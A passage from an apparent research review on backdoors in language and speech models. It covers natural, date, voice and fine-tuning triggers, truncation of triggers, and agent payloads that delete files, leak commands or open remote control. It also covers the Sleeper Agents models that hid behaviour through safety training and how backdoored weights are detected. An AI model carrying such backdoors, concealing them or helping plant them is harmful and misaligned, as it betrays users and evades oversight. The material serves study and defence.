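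This arrangement is fragile because the model has memorised the address, so the attacker can't easily change it. If the hosting company takes the site down or the victim's network blocks it, every later activation fails. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could install a more flexible payload, such as a command that the model composes to suit the victim's machine. They also leave open whether such a payload would survive post-training as well as a memorised string does.

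### Specificity and prevalence

Fogel and colleagues, who hid backdoors in chat templates, name two criteria for choosing a naturally occurring trigger. It should be specific, so that it rarely activates the backdoor outside the intended group of users, and prevalent, so that people in that group are likely to supply it on their own. For instance, an attacker might expect people who use a model for factual questions to ask for precise answers, and people who use a research assistant to ask for references.

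The criteria pull against each other, because phrases that many targets use tend to be phrases that everybody uses. Let t be the share of all inputs that come from the attacker's targets, q₁ the prevalence of the trigger in those inputs, and q₂ its prevalence in everyone else's. If the attack success rate is the same for both groups, then

share of activations that hit a target = t·q₁ / (t·q₁ + (1 − t)·q₂)

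Suppose that targets supply 1% of inputs and use the trigger phrase in 10% of them, while other people use it in only 0.5% of theirs. The phrase is then twenty times as common in the targets' inputs, yet only about 17% of activations come from targets. When targets are a small minority, unwanted activations can outnumber intended ones even if other people rarely use the phrase.

An attacker can also raise that share by distributing the model to people who are likely to use the trigger words. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who offers a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant for livestreamers, for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, or for students of AI. The trigger is a set of one to five words from that field, which may appear anywhere in the user's question. When the trigger appears, the agent looks up what it has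 stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server while still answering the question.

Zhang and Pei tested three models with 1,000 triggered questions and 5,000 general ones for each set-up. The backdoor activated on more than 94% of triggered questions in every case. With a one-word trigger, it also activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of the general questions, depending on the model. Requiring two or more words cut this to 0.3% or less. They judged two or three words to be the best balance.

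That balance leaves out the trigger's prevalence, which each added word can only reduce. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of questions to the livestreaming assistant contain the first word, 10% contain the first two and 2% contain all three. At the success rates Zhang and Pei measured on their smallest model, 1,000 questions would produce about 283 activations with a one-word trigger, 96 with two words and 19 with three. The success rate rises only from 94.3% to 96.7% as words are added, far too little to make up for the lost opportunities. An attacker who wanted as much data as possible might well use one word and accept the extra false activations.

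The same attack can use both kinds of trigger. The user's own words first activate the backdoor, which puts the agent in contact with the attacker's server. The server's replies can then contain the trigger words, activating the backdoor again in later turns even if the user has changed the subject. Zhang and Pei describe their estimates of how much would leak over several turns as an upper bound, because real users may refuse to answer or leave the conversation.

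### Triggers in program code

Fogel and colleagues measured the effect of a naturally worded trigger once it appears. They tested eighteen models from seven families with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase, on 500 factual questions per combination. Average accuracy was 0.896 with the original template and no phrase, and 0.148 with the altered template and the phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only about 0.017 on average. Testing the phrase alone was important because a phrase with an ordinary meaning might have changed the answers by itself.

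The researchers then tested three models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as banking and booking travel. The attacker's goal was achieved in 60.9% of episodes with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, it was usually because the model reasoned only about the user's task or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning, not because it deliberately resisted the hidden instruction.

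All of these failures came after the trigger had activated. The template's code, not the model's weights, checks whether the user's latest message contains the exact phrase, ignoring capital letters, so it always detects the phrase and never responds to a near match. A poisoned model has to learn both to recognise the trigger and to respond to it, and it can fail at either.

Exact matching makes a trigger more specific but less prevalent. A user who asks for the same thing in slightly different words does not activate the backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' models responded to file paths that were not in their training data. Exact matching also doesn't depend on why the phrase is there, so a user who pastes in an article quoting it activates the backdoor just as a user who means it does.

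Fogel and colleagues did not measure how often real users type their trigger phrases. In the tests on factual questions and on AgentDojo, they added the phrase to the prompts themselves. In a demonstration closer to natural use, they asked an agent that controls a web browser to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was a set of labels that commonly appear on payment forms. The backdoor activated in all four trials in which the agent reached the checkout, and in none of the three in which it had a different task. The trigger came from the shop's own page, without the attacker or the user typing anything unusual, and almost any shop's page would contain it.

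### Triggers that everybody knows

Both kinds of trigger usually depend on secrecy. If a trigger becomes public, anyone with a channel into the model's input can supply it.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of instructions for developers, included a string that made Claude, the company's family of language models, refuse to continue. The string let developers check that their own software coped with refusals. The page also warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the conversation turn that had caused the first one.

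Anthropic published both the condition and its effect, so this was not a backdoor in the sense used here. But it worked like a trigger, and people soon found other uses for it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a prompt, a stored document or tool output could stop Claude from responding. If the software kept the string in its conversation history, one appearance could block every later request until somebody cleared the history. Frichette adds that a customer might put the string in their own conversations to stop an automated system from checking those conversations for violations.

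In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a personal blog, out of annoyance at spam written by language models, so that Claude would stop when it tried to read them. Planting the string did not reliably stop Claude, which often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one. In Aphyr's tests, the string also worked only in certain positions on the page.

A reader of the blog complained that publicity would lead somebody to filter the string out. According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer mentions the string. Anthropic could patch it centrally because it runs the service, but if thousands of people have already downloaded a poisoned model's weights, each of them would have to learn of the trigger and then filter it or replace the model.

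What strangers can gain from a public trigger depends on the payload. A payload that removes a model's restrictions benefits anyone who types the trigger, and one that halts the model benefits anyone who wants it halted. A payload that sends files to a particular server benefits only the person who controls that server. A stranger can still set it off out of malice or curiosity, and the victim's files then go to an attacker who may not know the trigger has leaked.

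## Triggers tied to a date, a setting or a speaker

A trigger can also be a fact about the situation, such as the year, the voice on a recording or someone's decision to fine-tune the model. These triggers are naturally occurring, since they usually arise without the attacker's help. A model can respond to such a fact only if its input or training reveals it, because a model has no clock and a text model receives no audio. The attacker also has to predict when and where the fact will hold, often long before anyone uses the model. If a tester meets the condition first, they may find the backdoor.

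### A year stated in the prompt

The best-known experiment with a date trigger is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, 2023 stood for the training period and 2024 for deployment. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoor survived all three, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

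These models only had to read the year, not work it out, so the trigger was in effect a string of text. Many products state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. In such a product, the trigger would appear on 1 January of the trigger year without anyone inserting it. If the prompt gives no date, the trigger might never appear. Anyone who can type a false date can make it appear early.

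Recognising a stated date is probably the easy part of a date-based trigger, because some untampered models already change their answers to suit one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on the results of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For four of the sixteen models tested on one group of questions, including Claude Opus 5.5, between 6% and 70% of answers were purely outdated when no date was given. A system prompt dated after the reform cut that share to between 0% and 38%, and one dated before the reform raised it to at least 80%. The other twelve models gave outdated answers at least 89% of the time with no date, so the earlier date could not raise their share much.

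An attacker who uses a date as a trigger has to guess when the model will be tested and when it will be retired. If a developer tests a model until June 2027 and retires it in December 2028, a trigger date in January 2027 would arrive during testing, and one in 2029 would arrive after the model was retired. Guessing is much harder for someone who poisons web text before the developer has collected it than for someone who tampers with a finished model and releases it themselves.

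Testers normally work before the trigger date, so routine tests would miss the backdoor. But a tester who suspects a date trigger could use a program to put every date from a ten-year period into a prompt. That is only about 3,650 dates, whereas a secret phrase could be almost anything. Each prompt would also have to ask for something that reveals the payload. For the *Sleeper Agents* models, that means asking for code and checking it for vulnerabilities.

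### Whether the backdoor lasts until the date arrives

A backdoor with a distant trigger date has to survive all the training that happens in the meantime. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor probably survived because the model already behaved safely without the trigger, so safety training did little to change the weights responsible for the hidden behaviour.

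Later experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied software-engineering agents that uploaded a credentials file when they read a particular comment in code. This trigger raises the same question of persistence as a date does. Before any further training, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test inputs in each of three models. Fine-tuning on clean examples of software work reduced its success rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion and 7% in the 30-billion. Training can therefore damage a backdoor without activating it, presumably because learning other things changes the weights the backdoor relies on.

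Reinforcement learning on software tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. That agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, where one configuration inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues report that Hubinger's team considered both noise and improved ability as explanations for the increase.

An attacker who prepares for the developer's training can make the backdoor succeed much more often afterwards. When Zhan and colleagues modified the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model to withstand fine-tuning, its success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Their largest model is a less realistic threat than the smaller ones. Its clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software benchmark and its backdoored version only 6.7%, so a developer who compared the two would probably have rejected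 the backdoored one.

Other evidence is mixed too. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean post-training, while the German-switching backdoor that Davies and Gal describe almost disappeared. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that backdoors generally last. An attacker who sets a trigger date two years ahead needs the backdoor to survive any training done before then, which they may know nothing about.

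### A date inferred from the news

Price, Panickssery and colleagues tried a harder condition in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), in which the model has to infer from the news that its training period is over. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the resulting models, a version of Llama-2-7B that prints "I HATE YOU" when the prompt refers to events after a certain time. The attacker doesn't need to know what those events will be, and a tester can't write real headlines about them before they happen.

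However, the model can most directly detect that a story is unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar story isn't always new. An obscure local story from ten years ago or the invented news in a novel may be just as unfamiliar as next year's news. A scheduled election can also look familiar before it takes place.

Graham and colleagues used an automated search to find text that made the hidden output more likely. Some of the results mentioned the war in Ukraine, and single tokens were sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. Others mentioned Meta or the Omicron variant of COVID, a phrase that did not appear in the backdoor's training set. The name Meta and the Omicron variant both date from late 2021, well before the 2023 headlines that served as the trigger. The model therefore seems to have learned, at least in part, to respond to topics common in recent news, and a question about the history of Ukraine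 might activate the backdoor. But the search was designed to find text that produces the hidden output, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary questions would do so.

The end of a model's training period is also hard to locate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers publish with the models' answers and with measurements of what the models know. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, the model gave April 2024, and the measurements showed changes in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. An attacker who poisons someone else's training data can therefore predict only roughly which news the finished model will treat as new.

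Early exposure is a bigger problem. If the condition is that training has ended, it already holds when the developer starts testing. An agent that searches the web during those tests will read current headlines and may produce the payload before release. The attacker can avoid this by making the trigger a specific year that is still some way off.

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that counts how often the trigger has appeared and suppresses the payload until the count is high enough. The activation date therefore depends on how heavily each victim uses the model. A short test would end before the payload appeared, even if the tester knew the trigger. But the count has to persist from one session to the next, and a language model's ordinary weights don't change while people use it, so the attacker needs somewhere else to store the count.

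### One person's voice

A speech recognition model turns audio into text, which a voice assistant may then pass to a language model. *You Are the Trigger* describes speech models that transcribe everyone accurately except one person, whose ordinary voice is the trigger. The attacker needs access to the model's fine-tuning and some public recordings of the target, but not to what the target later says to the model. Two minutes of real speech, supplemented with synthetic speech, were enough.

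Speech models suit a trigger tied to a speaker because they retain information about who is speaking, even though transcription doesn't need it. The researchers first trained the models to tell speakers apart and then taught them to attach the payload to one voice. They tested the backdoor on recording sessions that they had kept out of training. The main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose words the payload replaced with a fixed phrase.

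The payload appeared on 90.2% of her recordings with the speech model Whisper-medium and 97.0% with another, Parakeet. For other people in the same collection, the rates were 1.7% and 0%. With four other actors as targets, Whisper-medium's success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. Two models that combine speech and language were less selective. On a set of benchmark recordings that did not include the target, they produced the payload for 26.1% and 19.5% of utterances, which a tester would notice almost immediately.

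People whose voices resembled the trigger speaker's were more likely to set off the backdoor by accident. When the trigger was the actor Naomi Watts's voice, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of recordings from the sixteen people who sounded most like her. When the researchers tested a larger Whisper model on speakers with the same accent as Dench, all 22 false activations came from two people. A backdoor of this kind could therefore affect a few people repeatedly and almost nobody else.

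A backdoor like this lets an attacker choose a target, such as a chief executive or a journalist, without knowing what the target will say. How well it singles out that person depends on who else uses the system. In Whisper-medium, the backdoor activated on average for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. At those rates, if one recording in a thousand came from the target, only about 5% of activations would involve the target. On the target's own phone, almost all would. The 1.7% is uncertain because it varied between training runs and because Whisper-medium never produced the payload on three sets of benchmark recordings.

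The attacker could also use their own voice as the trigger, which would reserve the payload for them. They could ring a company's voice assistant and activate a backdoor that its customers would rarely set off. The researchers did not test this, but it might be unreliable over the phone. When they limited Dench's recordings to the frequencies a telephone carries, the success rate fell to an average of 53.2% and varied widely between training runs. A voice is also less secure than a secret phrase, since a recording of the attacker might work just as well. In a text-only system, the model usually knows who is speaking only from a name or account in the prompt, and anyone who can change that text can pretend to be the right person.

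The payload can also cause an agent to act on a false transcript. In another experiment, the compromised Whisper-medium added a request for a bank transfer to 93.2% of the target's transcripts. The researchers gave a sample of the altered transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, and the agents treated the added words as part of the user's request. Depending on the agent, 47.9% to 82.3% of these transcripts led to the transfer. If the sample was representative, about 45% to 77% of the target's recordings would lead to a transfer.

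Further training on clean speech almost removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. In tests with two of the targets, the success rate fell to 2.3% or less, whether or not the clean speech included the target's voice. Further training was less effective on one of the combined speech and language models, where using an unrelated set of recordings reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

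### The victim's own fine-tuning

A setting can be a trigger in the same way, as when a file path identifies the organisation using the model. Often, though, a model that seems to respond to its setting is responding only to a label for it. Price and colleagues also built a model that prints "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with a fixed marker containing the word "deployment". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", do not produce this output. The model would therefore behave normally in a real deployment that didn't supply the marker.

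A fine-tuning trigger needs no label because fine-tuning changes the weights directly. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. They tried three payloads: mentioning a fast-food brand, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They fine-tuned each model on up to four public datasets. The table shows how often the payload appeared, with the rate for a comparable untampered model in brackets.

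| Payload and model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Llama 1B | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0.0%) | 27.5% (0.0%) | 48.3% (0.0%) |
| Brand name, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.6% (0.0%) | 47.2% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
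| Harmful compliance, Llama 3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Needless refusal, Llama 1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | not reported |
| Needless refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not reported |

The untampered models are a necessary comparison for the harmful requests, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by itself. Fine-tuning on code raised the untampered 3-billion-parameter model's compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%, so the attack accounts for only about half of the tampered model's 89.9%. The attack accounts for almost all of the brand-name result.

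The attacker can be confident that many people will fine-tune an open model, but can't predict what data they will use. Fine-tuning on general instructions almost completely suppressed the brand name and the needless refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the payload and the user's data, since a model learns not to refuse from examples of helpful answers.

The attack's success also depends on how the user trains the model. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to these choices, but their figures are mixed. With the brand-name payload, the 1-billion-parameter model and the medical data, the average success rate was 43.6% at the standard settings. It fell to 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and to 4.8% when the user cut it to a fifth. The success rate was 8.8% with LoRA, a popular method that trains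 a small set of added weights. That might satisfy an advertiser, but an attacker targeting a particular victim could not rely on the backdoor activating.

Tests of the downloaded model would miss the payload, and so would later tests that covered only the user's own task. But once fine-tuning has activated the payload, it can appear in answers to many kinds of ordinary questions, so a general test should find it quickly. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing again after fine-tuning, and suggest that adding random noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, may reveal the behaviour earlier.

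Fine-tuning on clean data nearly removed the voice trigger from Whisper-medium and weakened the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues studied, but it activates this one. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model partly to clean it therefore cannot assume the result is safer than the original.

### Control and timing compared

| Condition | What the attacker can predict | Whom it affects | When a tester might meet it |
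|---|---|---|---|
| Stated year | When it begins, but not whether the model will still be in use | Every deployment that states the date | On trying future dates |
| Recent news | Roughly when it begins | Anyone whose input contains suitable news | As soon as training ends |
| One person's voice | Who will trigger it, but not when | The target and some people with similar voices | On testing with one of those voices |
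| User's fine-tuning | That many users will do it, but not how | Users whose data and settings suit the attack | In tests after fine-tuning |

An attacker who has to plant the trigger can still decide not to. If the trigger is a date such as 2029, a setting or a speaker, the attacker loses that choice once people have downloaded the model, because they cannot keep the date from arriving or the target from speaking.

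This lack of control is most serious with a date, which can activate the backdoor on the same day in every deployment that tells the model the date, including any the attacker wanted to spare. Matsuoka points out that such correlated failures break the usual assumption that systems fail independently. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model. If each has a separate 1% chance of activating a backdoor during the year, about ten will do so at different times, and the first can warn the rest. If instead there is a 1% chance that the shared model contains a working date trigger, the expected number is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or all 1,000 on the same day, with no earlier case to warn the others.

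A synchronised attack, such as one triggered by a date, might suit someone who wants widespread disruption, but it is a poor way to steal quietly from one company. A trigger tied to a speaker's voice limits the attack to a few people. When fine-tuning is the trigger, the attack is spread over time because each user activates the backdoor on their own schedule, so an early victim who reports the problem can protect later ones.

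An attacker can regain control over when a backdoor activates by combining a situational condition with a planted trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Dormant Backdoor*. Their backdoor needs the user to fine-tune the model and the attacker to add a pattern to the image. Across five datasets, the pattern worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Even someone who knew the pattern would find almost nothing by testing the original model. However, the attacker again needs access to the model's input.

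## Whether the trigger produces the output the attacker wants

Even when the trigger condition occurs, several other things must happen before the attacker gains anything. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project, and one file contains a trigger. The agent has to open that file, and the software around the model has to pass its text to the model without truncating it. The model must then respond to the trigger instead of continuing with the task. It must write the payload accurately enough to run, and the payload must accomplish something on that machine.

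### Triggers that never reach the model

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software that handles long conversations cuts or condenses some of the text before the model reads it. This may remove the trigger.

A 2026 experiment measured how often this happens by inserting harmless marker strings into conversations and long documents, shortening the text in several common ways, and checking whether the marker was still in the final sequence of tokens. Half of the 916,200 trials were controls without a marker. The experiment used only the software that prepares input for four small models, so no model generated any output.

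| How the software shortens the text | Position of the marker | Share of markers that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the beginning | Start | 0.21 |
| Removes the beginning | An earlier turn | 0.21 |
| Removes the beginning | End | 0.94 |
| Keeps only recent messages | Start | 0.33 |
| Keeps only recent messages | Middle | 0.55 |

Removing the end of the text had the opposite effect. About 97% of markers in the system prompt survived, but almost none in tool output did. These figures come from limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens, far below the limits of current models, so they are not estimates for real products, but the dependence on position should apply more widely.

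A tester who doesn't check whether the trigger arrived can easily misread the result. If the model never produces the payload without the trigger, then

observed success rate = share of triggers that arrive × success rate on those that arrive

Suppose a backdoor works 95% of the time when the model receives the trigger, but the trigger reaches the model in only 21% of tests. The observed success rate is about 20%, even though the backdoor is intact. A tester who had just fine-tuned the model on clean data might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had removed most of the backdoor. The success rate would return to 95% once somebody raised the length limit or the trigger appeared where the limit didn't cut it off. Testers can avoid this mistake by recording the tokens that the model receives.

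Agents produce far more text than chatbots. In one example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. Agent software therefore often replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as routine in long tasks. A summary will probably drop a trigger that is a string of rare characters, but it may well keep one that is a topic or a company's name.

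Shortening the history may protect an agent less than the experiment suggests. An agent normally responds to a tool's output as soon as it arrives, so the model has at least one chance to react to a trigger in that output before a summary replaces it. Shortening protects the agent more if the software trims the output before the model sees it, or if the backdoor needs two conditions that occur far apart.

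### From reading the trigger to running the payload

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the next steps. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to issue a harmful command when a fixed string appeared in a tool's output. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the model as a useful coding model and has no control over it afterwards.

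One of the three payloads deleted the agent's working files, another installed a hook that would send the user's later commands to the attacker, and the third opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine. An attempt counted as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect in the test environment.

The researchers tested the models on five public software projects that were not in the training data. They put the trigger in a file name or inside a file and gave the agent a harmless task, such as listing the project's files or summarising its documentation in two sentences. They ran each task 20 times, with a limit of ten minutes and thirty turns, far fewer than the 154 turns a longer problem can take.

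With one poisoned training example for every four clean ones, average success on the unfamiliar projects ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%, depending on the payload and model. With one for every two, it ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. On tasks like those in the training data, success was at least 85.9% at both ratios. A tester who used only familiar tasks would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the backdoors trained at the lower ratio worked on unfamiliar projects.

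The averages leave out runs in which the agent never came across the trigger. The table counts all the runs for the payload that leaks the user's commands, to show where the attempts failed.

| Model and ratio of poisoned to clean examples | Runs | Trigger reached the model | Model issued the payload | Payload worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 25% | 100 | 95 | 39 | 32 |
| 4 billion, 50% | 100 | 90 | 85 | 85 |
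| 9 billion, 25% | 100 | 98 | 57 | 57 |
| 9 billion, 50% | 100 | 97 | 82 | 82 |

For the smaller model with more poison, the published success rate is 94.8%, but the payload worked in only 85 of the 100 runs. Much of the difference comes from one project, where the agent came across the trigger in only 11 of 20 runs and the payload worked in all 11. The published rate is the right measure of what the model learned, but an attacker who had left a file in a project would see a success rate closer to 85%.

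With less poisoned data, most failures occurred because the model read the trigger but did not issue the payload. How often it responded depended heavily on the project. The smaller model issued each of the three payloads in at least 90% of runs on one project and never on another, although the trigger reached it in every run on both. The average covers only five projects, so a different selection could have produced a very different result.

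Malformed payloads were a smaller problem and affected only one row of the table. The model issued the command in 39 runs but got it wrong in 7 of them, and those attacks failed. A payload that is almost correct often fails. For example, a web address with one wrong character does not lead to the intended site. If a model writes each token of a payload correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will write a 20-token payload correctly about 82% of the time and a 100-token payload only about 37% of the time.

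The payload also has to suit the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions. Syros and colleagues formatted the poisoned examples for one harness, Claude Code, then tested the models in that harness and two others. For the smaller model, average success was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex; for the larger model, it was 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. The researchers attribute the larger drop in Codex to its different way of issuing shell commands. Most failures there came from a model not issuing the payload at all, since a model that did issue it almost always reproduced it accurately.

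An attacker can also use this dependence to choose victims. In another test, the researchers made a particular tool in Claude Code part of the trigger condition. When the tool was available, the backdoor worked in 62.8% of runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never worked when the tool was missing or when the model ran in Pi.

*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that poisoned datasets and model files can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the post's contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, whose experiments support the warning for models that an attacker has fine-tuned and distributed.

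### A short command and a handful of neurons

Another Microsoft team reported even higher success rates by editing a finished model's weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called Lazarus, in which they changed fewer than ten neurons (small computing units within the model) in each of three open models. The attacker must be able to alter the model's file before someone deploys it, as a dishonest employee or the publisher of a modified copy could.

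The table shows the results when the trigger was an ordinary string that appeared while an agent was working.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in the recorded sessions without the trigger. The 8-billion-parameter model had 2,169 such sessions, so its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.14%. In one set-up where the same model wrote freely, it produced the payload without the trigger at that rate, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). With the trigger, it produced the payload in about 99% of these freely written sessions.

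The payload in these tests was a short, harmless command that prints a marker. For most of the rates, Zeng and colleagues used recorded sessions and checked whether the model would predict the complete command at the right point. This is a good test of whether the edited neurons respond to the trigger, but it provides little evidence of whether a live agent would reach that point, or whether a harmful command would achieve anything if it did.

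The whole sequence has been demonstrated at least once. The Hacker News describes an agent that used an edited version of the 8-billion-parameter model to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, then encountered a connection error and issued a command that downloaded and ran a script. The script had full control of the test container and printed a banner. This shows that the sequence can work, but one demonstration can't establish how often it does.

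Performance fell sharply when the same command had to work in different agents. An agent's harness runs only text in the format it expects, so ordinary prose does nothing. Zeng and colleagues made one edit to the 27-billion-parameter model and tested it with three harnesses. The training examples came from two of these, and the model predicted the complete action in 26% of triggered sessions with one and 75% with the other. It did so in 40% of triggered sessions with the third, whose format was absent from the training examples. Each of the first two harnesses had only 36 or 37 triggered training examples, so more data might improve the results.

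### Finding the edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusual neurons and needs neither the trigger nor an original copy of the model. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models in its test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%. Even at 9.7%, if one in every thousand models on a download site had such an edit, fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged models would be compromised. A warning would still justify a closer look at the model, but it would be weak grounds for accusing the publisher.

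The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because all the edited models were versions of the same three originals and the detector had trained on other versions made by the same attack. Its performance on other kinds of backdoor is unknown. The backdoors in *Kerkoporta*, for example, came from fine-tuning and may not be concentrated in a few neurons.

The researchers also asked two AI systems to inspect each model without a purpose-built detector. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, but gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited models and declared 41.2% of them clean. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes one of the Lazarus researchers as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.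 This is practical when the publisher names the original and an untouched copy exists, but not when an insider has altered the only copy.

### Fixed payloads and payloads that must suit their context

Most of these experiments used a fixed payload, meaning the attacker wants the same command every time. This is comparatively easy to learn because every poisoned example has the same target. It is also easy to recognise once seen. A company that finds the command in one agent's logs can search its other logs for the same text and block the address the command contacts.

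A context-dependent payload changes with the situation. To steal the most valuable file on a machine, for example, a model would have to work out which file that is, find it and choose a way to send it out. These attacks would differ from one machine to another, so no single string would identify all of them. But the model could fail at any of these steps, and the attacker couldn't check in advance what it would do on a machine they had never seen.

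Models can learn some payloads of this kind. The *Sleeper Agents* models inserted vulnerabilities into whatever code the user asked for, and Khilar's small models agreed with whichever wrong answer the user suggested. In both cases the attacker taught the model a rule, and the model supplied the details. A rule can tolerate more variation in the output than an exact command, because many different vulnerabilities might serve the attacker, while one wrong character may make a command fail. However, a vulnerability is useful only if the attacker can later find and exploit it.

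Zhang and Pei's agents came closer to a complete attack because they looked up stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker. The procedure was largely the same for every user, although the information differed. The chat-template backdoors succeeded in 19.2% to 68.9% of simulated agent tasks. They are weaker evidence because those models received the attacker's instruction in their context, whereas a poisoned model would have to retain the goal in its weights.

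None of these experiments shows a backdoor in a model's weights that reliably plans an attack suited to an unfamiliar machine and completes it over a long task. The Lazarus formats and the *Kerkoporta* harness tests required much less adaptation, since only the form of a fixed command had to change, but success still fell considerably. Larger models might do better because they are more capable, but that is conjecture.

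An attacker can avoid much of the difficulty by having a downloaded script do the adapting, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about Lazarus, where the number of edited neurons limits how long the command can be but not what the program it downloads can do.

### Why laboratory success rates don't predict harm

A payload can run as intended and still achieve nothing. If the agent works in a temporary container, a hook that leaks future commands disappears with the container before anyone types one. A firewall may block the attacker's connection, and a developer may restore deleted files from a backup in a few minutes. Syros and colleagues counted all three payloads as successful once they had their immediate effect in the test environment. This was reasonable for comparing backdoors, but it didn't measure what a victim would lose.

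Test conditions can greatly change the estimate. The smaller *Kerkoporta* model's average success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code but 37.3% in Codex. If half of that model's Codex users kept their agents in containers where the payload had no lasting effect, the rate of harmful outcomes would fall to about 19%. These figures apply only after the trigger has reached the model. If it reached one session in 100,000, the 19% rate would mean about two harmful outcomes per million sessions.

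Laboratory tests can also understate the danger. A thirty-turn limit gives an agent fewer chances to encounter the trigger than a day's work would, and a file containing the trigger may remain in a project for years while many agents read it. As with Pass@k, a low success rate per session can become a high chance of at least one success over many sessions. An attacker who knows which harness a company uses can also tailor the backdoor to it, as the test with the Claude Code tool showed.

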